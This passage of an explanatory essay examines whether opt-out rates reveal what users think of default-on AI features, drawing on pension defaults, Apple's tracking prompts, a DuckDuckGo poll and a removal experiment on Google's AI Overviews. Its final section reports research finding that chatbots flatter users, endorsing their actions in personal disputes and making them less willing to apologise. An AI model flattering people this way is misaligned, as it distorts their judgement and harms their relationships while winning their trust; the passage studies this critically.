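Some concessions are also smaller than they appear. *Microsoft may finally let you turn off some of Edge’s AI* (Vivek, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Microsoft was testing a switch in its Edge browser for AI features that run on the user's own computer, but that it was unclear exactly what the switch turned off. Meta said it was discontinuing its Instagram feature, but less than two weeks later Iowa Public Radio's *Opt in or opt out?* (2026) described the tool as "now-paused".

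### When more use costs the company money

A company that sells a product for a flat monthly fee can benefit when people use its AI features less, although critics often assume that companies want people to use AI as much as possible.

Suppose a chatbot subscription costs $20 a month and each answer costs the company one cent. The company has $17 left from a subscriber who asks 300 questions a month and $5 from one who asks 1,500. It would earn more if the second subscriber got the same value from fewer questions, so it has no direct reason to pad conversations or push people into using features they don't want. If it switches on a costly feature for everyone, the most likely reason is that it expects people to value the feature enough to keep paying.

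This is a good answer to the claim that more engagement always means more profit, but it doesn't show that a flat fee aligns the company's interests with its users'. The most profitable subscriber pays every month and rarely asks anything. A company can therefore gain by adding AI to a plan, raising the price and hoping that people use it sparingly, or by using a cheaper model that gives worse answers. Heavy use may also pay for itself through renewals, as in the earlier example of the chatbot's closing offers.

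The argument also covers only people who pay, whom Enzor-DeMeo has put at about 3% of Americans, according to The Next Web. He called AI "largely non-profitable" and predicted that AI services would soon carry more advertising. He has an interest in saying this because he runs a competitor to some of these companies, but the prospect of more advertising is the main weakness in the flat-fee argument.

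With advertising, each answer can bring in money as well as cost it. Leaving aside other costs, the company's monthly profit from one user is:

fee + number of answers × (advertising revenue per answer − computing cost per answer)

For the $20 subscriber who sees no adverts, the part in brackets is minus one cent, so every extra answer lowers the profit. For a user who pays nothing but sees adverts worth 1.5 cents per answer, it is plus half a cent. The company makes $1.50 from that user for 300 answers and $7.50 for 1,500, so it gains from anything that keeps the conversation going. Cheaper computing and higher advert prices both make each extra answer more profitable.

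A company that charges some users a flat fee and shows ads to the rest has reason to keep conversations short for subscribers and long for everyone else. If both groups get the same chatbot, the fee protects users from padded conversations only when subscriptions matter more to the company than advertising.

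## What an opt-out rate can and cannot measure

Critics attribute low opt-out rates to obstacles, while defenders attribute them to contented users. Either cause can produce the same rate. A third view is that nobody can learn much from an opt-out rate until someone has measured the obstacles separately.

### Three unknowns behind one number

A simple model shows the difficulty. Let n be the share of users whom a feature makes worse off. Let a be the share of those people who know there is a switch, and let e be the share of those who know about it and find it worth the effort. If nobody else opts out:

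opt-out rate = n × a × e

Suppose a company reports an opt-out rate of 1%. Perhaps the feature makes 20% of users worse off, a quarter of them know about the opt-out setting, and a fifth of those use it (0.2 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.01). Or perhaps it makes only 2.5% worse off, but 80% of them know about the setting and half of those use it (0.025 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.01). Out of 1,000 users, ten opt out in both cases, but the number who still have the feature and would be better off without it is 190 in the first case and 15 in the second.

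In this version of the model, the opt-out rate sets a minimum for the share of users who are worse off, but no useful maximum. Since a and e cannot be more than 1, at least 1% of users must be worse off.

Changes in the rate are just as ambiguous. If a newspaper explains where to find the switch and this raises *a* from 0.25 to 0.5, the rate doubles to 2%, although the feature harms no more people than before.

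Asking all users whether they know about the switch would tend to underestimate a, because a covers only the people whom the feature makes worse off, and they are more likely than others to have looked for the switch. Suppose 25% of all users know about it, but 60% of those who are worse off do. If e is 0.2, an analyst who used 25% for a would estimate n at 20%, when it is about 8%.

The value of e depends on how much people lose. A feature that wastes two minutes a week wastes more than 100 minutes a year, so it is worth spending ten minutes to find the switch. If the feature wastes only five seconds a week, the yearly loss is about four minutes, which doesn't justify the search. A feature that slightly annoys 40% of users can therefore have a lower opt-out rate than one that ruins the product for 2%. Some people who would gain a lot from opting out still won't, because they haven't noticed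 the loss or keep putting off the change.

### Refusing a feature that would help

Some people also switch off features that would have helped them. Let b be the share of the remaining users who do this:

opt-out rate = n × a × e + (1 − n) × b

The opt-out rate also no longer gives a minimum for how many users the feature harms. If n is zero and b is 1%, the rate is 1% even though the feature harms nobody. A 3% rate might only reflect a privacy scandal in the month the feature came out.

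Privacy is a likely reason for such refusals. Gottfried and colleagues found that about seven in ten American adults expect AI to make their personal information less secure, while only 3% expect it to make that information more secure. Someone with that expectation may switch off even a tool that never sends data off their computer. In the same survey, six in ten people who don't use chatbots said lack of interest was a major reason, and concerns about privacy and accuracy came next. People who never started using chatbots may differ from people who switch off a feature, but the answers suggest that many refusals do not follow from a bad experience with the product.

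Refusing a feature on principle can be the right choice. Someone who values privacy and refuses a feature because they understand what it does with their data would be worse off with it by their own standards, so they belong in n. Someone who refuses because they wrongly believe the feature will train a model on their letters belongs in b. Environmental objectors are harder to place because they may find a summary useful but refuse it over the electricity it uses. Their opt-out is then good evidence of what they want but poor evidence that the product serves its users badly. Someone who distrusts all algorithms may be right or wrong about a particular feature, and may never try it for long enough to find out.

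### How strongly defaults hold people

The best evidence on how much defaults matter comes from pensions. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) studied a large American health care and insurance company that changed its retirement savings plan in April 1998. Before then, employees had to sign up to join. Afterwards, the company enrolled new employees automatically and put 3% of their pay into a low-risk fund unless they declined.

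Madrian and Shea compared people hired in the year before the change with people hired in the year after it, looking at each group when its members had worked there for 3 to 15 months. Only 37% of those who had to sign up were saving, compared with 86% of those the company enrolled. The company had also started letting new employees join sooner, which might have explained part of the gap. To check, Madrian and Shea compared two groups that both had to sign up but had waited different lengths of time to become eligible. About 49% of each group took part, so the waiting period made little difference.

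Whether most employees appear to want to save depends on the default. Only 14% of the new employees were not saving, which suggests that most people wanted to save, but the earlier participation rate of 37% suggests that most did not. Suppose the two groups had similar wishes and nobody rejected the plan merely because it was the default. Then 37% would save under either rule, 14% would refuse under either rule, and the remaining 49%, whose wishes can't be inferred from either figure, would go along with whatever the company had chosen.

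The default also affected how much people saved. Among participants the company had enrolled, 76% contributed exactly 3%, compared with about 10% in the other groups. Many of those contributing 3% would otherwise have saved nothing. But the researchers' figures suggest that about 12% of the new employees would have joined anyway and chosen a different amount. Some seem to have taken the 3% as advice from their employer.

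Automatic enrolment also hid differences between groups of employees. When people had to sign up, participation ranged from 13% in the lowest pay group to 68% in the highest. With automatic enrolment, the range was only 80% to 95%. Younger and older users may likewise opt out of an AI feature at similar rates even if they don't like it equally.

Inertia was strikingly strong, given that pension savings matter far more to most people than a button in a browser. But many people intend to save and put it off, whereas few intend to try an AI sidebar. People can also overcome inertia. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examined nine American pension plans and found that automatic enrolment raised saving by only 0.6% of income in the long run, partly because people changed jobs and withdrew their money. Among employees whose contributions were also set to rise over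 time by default, only 40% went through with the first increase, and more opted out later. An opt-out rate from the first month may therefore be very different after two years.

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, looked beyond pensions. They combined 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out versions of the same choice, covering 73,675 people. For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised its uptake by 27 percentage points on average. The effect varied greatly. Defaults clearly raised uptake in 46 comparisons, had no clear effect in ten, and lowered it in two.

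Defaults influenced consumer decisions more than environmental ones, and they had more influence when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. Both could apply to an AI feature that arrives in an update to a familiar program, although users who distrust the company may disregard its recommendation. Because the results vary so much, subtracting 27 points from the share of people who have an AI feature switched on would not give a valid measure of genuine demand.

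### What happened when Apple made people answer

Apple's tracking rules offer evidence closer to AI settings. Since 2021, other companies' iPhone apps have had to ask users for permission before tracking them. Previously, apps could track anyone who had not found the setting to refuse. In *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, Skiera, Koschella and Kraft describe the change as one of the world's largest privacy initiatives.

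Companies had tracked people by default for years, but few users agreed to it when Apple first required apps to ask. SlashGear's *Ad Networks Were Right To Be Horrified By Apple's App Tracking Rules* reports that on 7 May 2021, soon after the requirement took effect, the analytics firm Flurry put the opt-in rate at 12% worldwide and 4% in the United States.

Other firms reported higher figures. Adjust, which sells app measurement tools, found that the opt-in rate rose from 16% in May 2021 to 25% in 2022, according to IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall*. About a year after the launch, its competitor AppsFlyer found that around 40% of mobile gamers in Britain, the United States and Canada consented to tracking, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *91% of App Store apps follow opt-in tracking rule*. In France, 58% did.

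These firms measure different apps and may count people differently. Flurry's *App Tracking Transparency Opt-In Rate* divides the number of people who allowed tracking by the number who allowed or denied it, but the "denied" figure combines two groups of users that Apple does not separate. Some of the increase over time may be due to companies getting better at asking, rather than people coming to like tracking. Adjust's *ATT opt-in rates* (2025) says that better prompts and messages have probably contributed.

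Even small differences in a prompt can change how many people agree. Apple uses one prompt to ask for permission to personalise its own adverts and requires other companies to use a different one. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) randomly showed one of the two to participants in a survey of 11,000 American and British adults. The share who agreed was 12.4 percentage points lower with the prompt for other companies than with Apple's own. The writer of a prompt can therefore influence people's answers even when they have to choose and there is no default.

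### When a choice is poor evidence

If a person saves when enrolled automatically but not when they have to sign up, it is unclear which choice reflects what they want. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a way to handle such conflicts.

Bernheim and Rangel divide every decision into the options and the "ancillary conditions", which are circumstances that may affect what someone chooses but should not affect a judgement about what is good for them. The prominence of a default is one example. They then replace ordinary revealed preference with a stricter test. Roughly, a person unambiguously chooses x over y only if they never choose y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

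Suppose someone keeps AI summaries on in an email program where they are on by default, but doesn't turn them on in another program where they are off by default. By the stricter test, that person's choices do not show whether they are better off with summaries. Someone who turns summaries off in the first program and leaves them off in the second has clearly chosen to do without them.

When choices conflict, an analyst can sometimes discard one of them. Bernheim and Rangel argue that this is justified when people misperceive their options, for example because they weren't paying attention, forgot something or wrongly predicted the consequences. They mention American visitors to Britain who look only left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. Stepping out in this way isn't evidence that the visitors want to be run over.

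This argument treats the two obstacles in the opt-out model differently. A user who has never heard of the switch doesn't know they have a choice, so an analyst should ignore their failure to use it. But a user who knows about the switch and decides it isn't worth ten minutes understands their options, so their choice is good evidence that the feature bothers them less than spending ten minutes to remove it would.

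If someone switches off a feature because they misunderstand what it does with their data, their opt-out is no better as evidence than the inaction of someone who didn't know they could switch it off.

Procrastination is harder to deal with. Someone may decide every Monday to switch off a feature at the weekend, and every weekend decide to leave it on. Bernheim and Rangel point out that some people would trust the choice made in advance and others the choice made in the moment, and that behaviour alone cannot settle which is better. Appealing to users' considered interests favours the more reflective choice. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about how people should decide.

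Bernheim and Rangel want evidence that a person misunderstood a choice, such as a simple test of what they knew, and they would still base the final judgement on choices the person made in better conditions. Critics of default-on AI therefore can't use this theory to dismiss every user who keeps a feature. Defenders can't rely only on how many times people have left a setting alone, because Bernheim and Rangel warn that people may understand their options best in an unusual situation. A user's answer to one clear question could therefore be better evidence than two years of leaving the setting untouched.

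### A vote that went 90% against AI

A poll can reach people who would never open a settings menu, but its result depends on who answers. In January 2026 DuckDuckGo held an online public vote with two options, "Yes AI" and "No AI". It received 175,354 votes between 16 and 26 January, 90% of them for "No AI", according to audience_mem in *DuckDuckGo's Public Vote Shows 90% Opposition to AI Integration in Search*.

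In Firefox, about 1% of users switched off all AI. That percentage isn't directly comparable with DuckDuckGo's, because Mozilla included everyone whose use of the browser it could measure, even people who had never thought about AI, while DuckDuckGo included only people who had decided to vote.

Many of those people voted before DuckDuckGo began promoting the vote. In an episode of the company's podcast, *Duck Tales*, two employees explain that before the official launch, a link to the vote was hidden on the "No AI" search page, which is for people who avoid AI. Someone found the link and shared it on the social network Bluesky. The vote had 10,000 responses within an hour or two, and almost 50,000, more than a quarter of the final total, before the promotion began.

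By 21 January there were just over 85,000 votes, about 93% of them for "No AI". The final result was 90%, so only about 87% of the later votes can have been for "No AI". This fits the idea that the most determined opponents voted first. But even the later voters were hardly a cross-section of the public. DuckDuckGo had announced the poll on Reddit, according to Cyber Daily's *DuckDuckGo asks, and the people answer* (2026), and the company presented it as part of a campaign. DuckDuckGo's founder, Weinberg, introduced the poll in *Yes AI or No AI, that is the question* by asking "Did anyone give you a choice?" and complaining that most technology companies ignored people who wanted to opt out. His company markets itself partly on offering that choice. People who were happy with AI in search had little reason to take part.

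Self-selection can give a minority view a large majority of the votes in a poll. Suppose 30% of the public would answer "No AI", but they are 21 times as likely to vote as everyone else. "No AI" would then get nine votes for every "Yes" vote, or 90% of the total.

TweakTown's *'AI should be a choice. Here's where you stand'* suggests that DuckDuckGo's users are especially wary of AI because they care about privacy. That may be true, but the article describes the voters as DuckDuckGo users, although anyone could vote.

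People who use DuckDuckGo's AI answers seem to like them. The answers, called Search Assist, appear on about a quarter of searches and have been among the highest-rated parts of the search engine, according to another episode of DuckDuckGo's *Duck Tales* (2026). The ratings come from people who choose to click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and anyone who has turned off Search Assist no longer sees answers to rate. DuckDuckGo therefore has two self-selected measures of opinion that conflict.

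A survey of a random sample suggests less opposition to AI summaries. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports on an August 2025 survey of 5,153 adults recruited by random sampling of home addresses. Among those who had seen AI summaries in search results, 20% found them extremely or very useful, 52% somewhat useful, and 28% not too useful or not useful at all. Pew's question was different from DuckDuckGo's, and a person could find summaries somewhat useful and still prefer a search engine without them. Even so, the 72% who found summaries at least somewhat useful make it hard to believe that nine in ten people reject them.

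Professional pollsters have trouble with self-selection too. Pew Research Center compared six online surveys, three of randomly recruited panels and three of volunteers, and found that the volunteer samples were about half as accurate (*Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*).

### How to estimate n

A company could get a much better estimate of n by asking a random sample of its users to choose. It would let them try the feature for two weeks, then show a screen with two equally prominent buttons, "Keep" and "Turn off". Neither would be selected in advance, and users would have to tap one to continue. Everyone in the sample would know about the choice and could make it in a second, so a and e would both be close to 1.

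Asking people to choose without a default can produce evidence for either side. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) describes an experiment on organ donation in which 82% of people agreed to donate when that was the default, 42% when they had to opt in, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. The low opt-out rate was therefore a good guide to what people would choose, while the low opt-in rate greatly understated their willingness to donate. An AI feature might produce the same pattern, which would help its defenders, or as few people might choose it as allowed tracking when Apple's prompt first appeared.

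Some people will tap whatever gets rid of the screen fastest, so the company should vary the order of the buttons. It should also test several wordings, since people answered Apple's two prompts so differently.

To find out why few people opt out, the company could vary the friction at random. One group would have the switch in the settings, as before. A second group would also receive a message explaining where it is, which should bring a close to 1. A third would receive a message with a button that turns the feature off immediately, which should bring e close to 1 as well. If nobody refuses a helpful feature, the two cases from the start of this section would produce these opt-out rates:

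| What users get | n = 20%, a = 0.25, e = 0.2 | n = 2.5%, a = 0.8, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch in settings | 1% | 1% |
| Message explaining where it is | 4% | 1.25% |
| Message with an off button | 20% | 2.5% |

The two cases have the same opt-out rate until the company removes the obstacles. Removing them also shows how large each obstacle was. In the first case, telling people about the switch quadruples the rate, so a, the share of people who already knew about it, must have been a quarter.

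Real results would be less clear. Some people won't read the message, and those who learn about the switch from it may be less determined than those who went looking for it. The 20% would also include many people who find the feature only a small nuisance. In the first case, four-fifths of the people who press the button would not have gone into the settings even if they had known where to look. The company could estimate how many people mind the feature a little and how many mind it a lot by testing several levels of friction, such as one tap, one minute and five minutes.

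An easy off switch also makes it easier for people to refuse a feature that would help them, so the company would need a survey to separate n from b. It could ask people who opted out why, and what they thought the feature did. Someone who objected to a use of their data that never happened would probably belong in b.

The company should also survey people who kept the feature, asking whether they knew about the switch and whether they would rather be without the feature. Even a rough survey could tell the two cases apart, because 190 of the 990 people who remain (19%) are worse off in the first case and 15 (1.5%) are in the second. A form that appears only when someone opts out would miss all of these people. The company would have to choose people at random and follow up with those who didn't reply, or its survey could have the same problem as DuckDuckGo's vote.

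These methods all assume that users can tell whether a feature makes them worse off. A user who doesn't recognize the harm will tap "Keep", ignore the off button and give a satisfied answer in the survey. To detect the harm, researchers would have to take the feature away from some people at random and measure how they get on without it.

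## What experiments show when a feature is taken away

Researchers can measure what a feature is worth to people by removing it for randomly chosen users. Because no one has to opt out, the obstacles that distort opt-out rates don't affect the result.

Google could easily run such an experiment on AI Overviews, but it has not published one. Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran one without Google's help and reported it in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*.

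### Two weeks without AI Overviews

The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, on a desktop computer. Of the 3,710 people who started the screening survey, 1,065 entered the experiment, according to PPC Land. The researchers excluded 19 people because they worked for Google rating search results.

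Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks. It also assigned them at random to one of three groups:

- 396 people used Google Search as usual.
- 374 people saw no AI Overviews. The extension removed each one and moved the other results up to fill the gap.
- 295 people went to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, whenever they searched.

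Agarwal and Sen published a draft in April 2026 and revised it in June. Agarwal (2026), in *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*, summarises the revised results for the first two groups. When an overview appeared, people clicked on 39.8% fewer ordinary search results. The share of searches in which they visited no outside website rose by 34.5%. Clicks on adverts did not change, and neither did the number of searches. The revision altered the April figures only slightly:

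| | April draft | June revision |
|---|---|---|
| Searches analysed | 70,132 | 68,089 |
| Searches that triggered an overview | 42% | 41% |
| Clicks per search, overview hidden | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Clicks per search, overview shown | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Searches without a click, overview hidden | 54% | 54% |
| Searches without a click, overview shown | 72% | 73% |

All but the top two rows cover only searches that triggered an overview, or would have if the extension had not hidden it. The two groups clicked about equally often on other searches, which suggests that the missing overviews caused the difference, rather than some other effect of the extension.

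Earlier studies had to compare searches that triggered a summary with searches that did not. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* did this with the browsing records of 900 American adults. The comparison could mislead, because people with simple questions may be more likely to get a summary and less likely to need a website anyway. This mattered little in Agarwal and Sen's sample, where people with overviews hidden clicked 0.61 times per search that would have triggered one and 0.66 times per search that would not.

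After two weeks, the researchers paid the participants, who could then remove the extension. About 60% kept it, and the researchers swapped their groups. People who lost their overviews clicked more, and people who got them back clicked less, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality*.

Liz Reid, who leads Google's search products, has explained the lost clicks by saying that overviews reduce "bounce clicks", meaning visits that people abandon almost at once. Losing those clicks would benefit users. The June revision tested this explanation. If overviews mainly spared people useless visits, the extra visits in the group without overviews should have been shorter. But in both groups, about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds, and about four in ten clicks led back to the search results.

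That is a problem for Google's explanation, but it doesn't prove that users lost anything by missing those visits. By the experiment's measures, a visit is high-quality even if someone spends two minutes on the page looking for a fact that a summary would have given them in five seconds.

The experiment also detected no immediate gain for Google. In the April draft, people with overviews made an average of 98 searches in two weeks, and people without them made about five fewer. The margin of error on that difference runs from roughly 22 fewer searches to 12 more, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect on how much people search.

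Google may have shown overviews to defend its business. On Seufert's podcast episode *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, the host says people at Google accepted that websites would lose traffic, but asked what else the company could have done when ChatGPT threatened it. If overviews keep people from moving to a rival chatbot over several years, a two-week count of clicks on adverts would not measure that gain.

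### How much a survey can miss

At the end of the experiment, participants rated their satisfaction with Google Search, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. People with and without overviews gave almost identical ratings, averaging about 4 out of 5 on each question.

More than 95% of people in these two groups said they had noticed no change to their search page or were unsure. Nothing had changed for the group that kept overviews, but the other group had lost a feature that would have appeared in about four in ten of their searches, usually at the top of the page. The researchers read the comments of people who were unsure and found nobody who had worked out what was missing.

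Some commentators read these results as proof that the feature is useless. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, argues that they demolish Google's main defence, under a headline saying that AI Overviews "Give Users Nothing". Wang, Gleason and colleagues make much the same claim in the title of their paper on a second experiment, *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience*, which Lazuk (2026) discusses in *Examining New Research*.

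A more cautious reading is that any benefit was too small or too forgettable for the survey to detect. In the April draft, people without overviews made about 7.6 extra clicks over the two weeks on the affected searches. If each visit took 30 seconds, overviews saved the typical user less than four minutes, before subtracting the time spent reading them. A person might welcome each small saving but remember none when filling in a questionnaire. Agarwal makes a similar point to Seufert, warning that the survey may have missed small gains in convenience.

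The survey's size also limits its precision. In their plan for the experiment, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), Agarwal and Sen calculated how many people they needed to detect a change in clicks, and listed the survey only as a secondary outcome. About 320 people in each of the first two groups completed it. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about ±0.14 points.

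That is narrow enough to rule out a large benefit for most users, and PPC Land reports that the researchers call the results "precisely estimated nulls". But if overviews made one user in ten a full point happier and did not affect anyone else, the average would rise by 0.1 points, and a survey of this size would miss that change about seven times in ten.

Average satisfaction can also stay the same after overviews are removed if some people like them and others dislike them equally. The click data contain a hint of such a split. Hiding overviews added about 0.28 clicks per search among people who were comfortable with AI tools but only 0.15 among everyone else, so the first group had apparently been relying on the summaries more. The April draft doesn't give this breakdown for satisfaction, so we can't tell whether that group also valued the summaries more.

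The survey could also have missed harm. Participants rated how good the information seemed, and someone who believed a mistaken summary would have had no reason to rate it lower. To find out whether people were better informed with or without overviews, researchers would have to give them questions with known answers and check what they believed afterward.

The screening also excluded anyone who had already left Google for another search engine because of its AI summaries, so the sample missed some of the people with the strongest objections. Firefox's opt-out figures similarly omit people who had already left Firefox because of its AI features.

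Google has since changed the feature. According to *The AI Overview Just Swallowed the SERP*, it confirmed on 28 August 2026 that some overviews now expand automatically into a long answer, which pushes the ordinary results down the page. Google said its research showed that users found this version more helpful, but it did not publish the research. Agarwal and Sen tested the older, shorter version, so their results don't directly contradict the company.

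### Noticing a feature and missing it

Overviews affected clicks only when they appeared at the top of the page. In the April draft, hiding an overview there raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search. Hiding one lower down made no difference (0.68 and 0.69). Google decides where each overview goes, so the lower ones may have appeared on different kinds of searches, such as searches for a particular website.

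Agarwal suggests to Seufert that people read whatever comes first and are satisfied if it answers their question. Without an overview, they click on a link and are just as satisfied. If so, heavy use of overviews reflects their placement and isn't evidence that people would ask for them.

Agarwal also proposes a design in which Google tells users that an overview is available and lets them decide whether to open it. The number who opened it would be far better evidence of demand than the number who see it now. He doubts that Google would make overviews less prominent without regulation, because its incentives favor keeping them prominent.

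The result also helps explain how a feature can have a very low opt-out rate without measurably helping its users. People who can't tell whether a feature is present are unlikely to look for a way to remove it.

### AI Mode and the people who escaped it

In the third group, the extension sent every search to AI Mode. People could avoid this by uninstalling the extension and losing a bonus payment, or they could keep it and work around it, usually with another extension that added "udm=14", the code for Google's links-only results, to their searches.

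Agarwal and Sen counted either act as leaving the experiment. The AI Mode group therefore provides a rare measurement of opt-outs, because researchers randomly assigned people to an AI feature and recorded who refused it, including those who used a workaround.

Some people would have left whatever the extension did, perhaps because they disliked having their browsing recorded. In the other two groups, 713 of 770 people stayed for the full two weeks, so roughly 7% would probably have left anyway. People with and without Overviews left at similar rates, but people in AI Mode left considerably faster. The best measure of the AI Mode opt-out rate would be the share who left minus that 7%, but the appendix to the April draft plots their departures as a curve and does not state a final percentage.

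Those who stayed rated their overall satisfaction 1.14 points lower on a five-point scale than people using ordinary search did, according to PPC Land. They also rated the quality of information 1.15 points lower and the ease of finding it 0.87 points lower. These differences are very large, and they show that the survey could detect a bad experience after two weeks, even if it was not sensitive enough to detect a small convenience.

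Agarwal and Sen nevertheless treat this part of the experiment as exploratory, because the people who stayed were no longer a random group. If 30 of 100 people in AI Mode would rate it 1 out of 5 and the other 70 would rate it 3, the true average is 2.4. If the 30 leave before the survey, the measured average is 3, which overstates satisfaction with AI Mode. The real fall in satisfaction was therefore probably larger than the reported one.

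For clicks, the error could go the other way. People who stayed in AI Mode made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.53 in ordinary search. But people who like visiting websites had the most reason to leave, and without them the remaining group would click less even if AI Mode had changed nobody's behaviour.

The results also reflect compulsory use, so the exits are good evidence against making AI Mode the only option but poor evidence against offering it. Navigational searches made up 18% of the total, and someone looking for their bank's login page doesn't need a conversation. That person might detest AI Mode for such searches and still choose it for planning a holiday.

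The bonus also made leaving expensive, so some people who disliked AI Mode presumably put up with it for the money. Companies create the same problem when users who opt out lose money or other functions.

Together, the results for the AI Mode group and for overviews suggest that whether people leave depends heavily on how much a feature interrupts them. Many will leave, even if doing so has drawbacks, when a feature spoils something they do several times a day.

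### What people learned from losing social media

Economists and political scientists have run longer removal experiments on social media and measured a wider range of outcomes. None tested generative AI, but they show several ways people's use of a product can differ from their judgement of it.

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. They first asked users how much money they would want to do this, and the median answer was about $100. Among those who would accept less than $102, they randomly chose some to deactivate.

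People who gave up Facebook for an experiment gained about an hour a day and spent more time with friends and family. They knew less about the news but reported slightly higher well-being. Several weeks after the experiment ended, they still used Facebook's mobile app over 20% less than the comparison group.

All these people could have deactivated their accounts for free at any time. Their decision to stay, and the sums they asked for, suggested that they valued Facebook highly. Their later behaviour suggests that some had overestimated its value and learned this only by going without it. A trial in which people use an AI feature for two weeks and then choose whether to keep it would not give them that experience, so researchers would also need to make them spend time without it before asking.

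Some people know they use a product too much. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave some of about 2,000 Android phone owners a tool for setting daily time limits on their own future use of apps such as Facebook and YouTube. The tool reduced their use of these apps by about 16% over 12 weeks, even though nobody paid them to set limits. A person with perfect self-control would not need such a limit. The researchers estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

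An on-off switch would record very little of this. Someone who wants to spend half as long talking to a chatbot, but not give it up, leaves it on, and the company counts them as a satisfied user. If the company also offered a daily limit, it could count how many people set one and so detect a kind of dissatisfaction that the opt-out rate doesn't measure.

Time spent can also mislead in the other direction. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to compare two feeds among consenting Facebook and Instagram users for three months around the 2020 American election. Some users kept the usual feed, in which an algorithm chooses what to show first, and others saw the newest posts first.

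Switching Facebook users to a chronological feed reduced their time on the platform by about a fifth. They spent 37% more time each day than the average American user, compared with 73% more for people who kept the usual feed (1.37 ÷ 1.73 = 0.79). The switch did not measurably change their political knowledge or polarisation. As with AI Overviews, removing a feature had a large effect on behaviour but little or no effect on survey responses.

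These figures show why a company that earns money from people's attention would prefer the algorithm, but not whether users should. People may have spent less time on the chronological feed because it was duller or because it was easier to put down. Either could cause the same drop in engagement, but the change would probably serve users' considered interests only if the feed was easier to put down.

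People sometimes use a product only because everyone else does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) studied this in an experiment with more than 1,000 American university students, reported in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They asked students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students kept using it. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. But students were willing to pay, on average, $28 to have everyone, including themselves, give up TikTok together, and $10 for Instagram.

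These students valued both platforms, but partly because it is unpleasant to be the only one missing out. Anyone who looked only at their individual choices would miss that reason. An opt-out switch can't reveal this kind of preference, because each user who presses it leaves alone.

Searching the web is more private than posting on Instagram, so people who hide AI overviews don't miss out socially. But the overviews may create a different collective problem. They draw on websites that depend on visitors for advertising and subscription revenue. Links inside the overviews supply only about 8% of all clicks, according to an article by Agarwal and Sen, who warn that AI search could weaken the incentive to produce the information it relies on.

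One person who hides AI Overviews and visits a few more websites each week will not keep any of those sites in business. A user could therefore reasonably keep the convenient summaries while wishing that Google would withdraw them for everyone. Researchers could test for this by adapting the question Bursztyn and colleagues asked students. They would ask people what they would want in return for losing AI Overviews while others kept them, and then what they would want, or be willing to pay, for everyone to lose them at once.

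## Whether people switch off flattery and manipulation

Opt-outs can discourage harmful designs only if people turn off the features that harm them. AI Overviews were an easy test of this, because most people who lost them didn't notice. Flattery and emotional pressure are a harder test, because they can damage a person's judgement or relationships while making that person want to keep using the product.

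### Preferring the advice that misleads

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often chatbots flatter people and how the flattery affects them. They studied social sycophancy, in which a model approves of a user's actions, opinions or character, rather than agreeing with a factual mistake.

The researchers tested 11 language models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. When people asked for personal advice, the models endorsed their actions or plans 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Other members had ruled against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them on average.

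Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. People who received endorsement became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship:

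| | Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | Imagined dispute, "human" or AI adviser | Real dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief in being right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

Three-quarters of participants who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault in letters to the other person in the dispute, compared with half of those who had read endorsement.

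People nevertheless preferred the flattering responses, rating their quality 9% to 15% higher. In the experiments on tone and on real disputes, they also trusted the flattering model 6% to 9% more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again. Participants often described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and people who believe the advice they got was impartial have no reason to look for a way to turn flattery off.

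People who say after one conversation that they would come back may not do so. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval, so the results can't show how much the flattery made people stubborn and how much the criticism made them apologetic. That matters little for the imagined disputes, where outsiders had already judged the person to be in the wrong. But nobody had established who was at fault in the real disputes, and some participants may have been right not to apologise.

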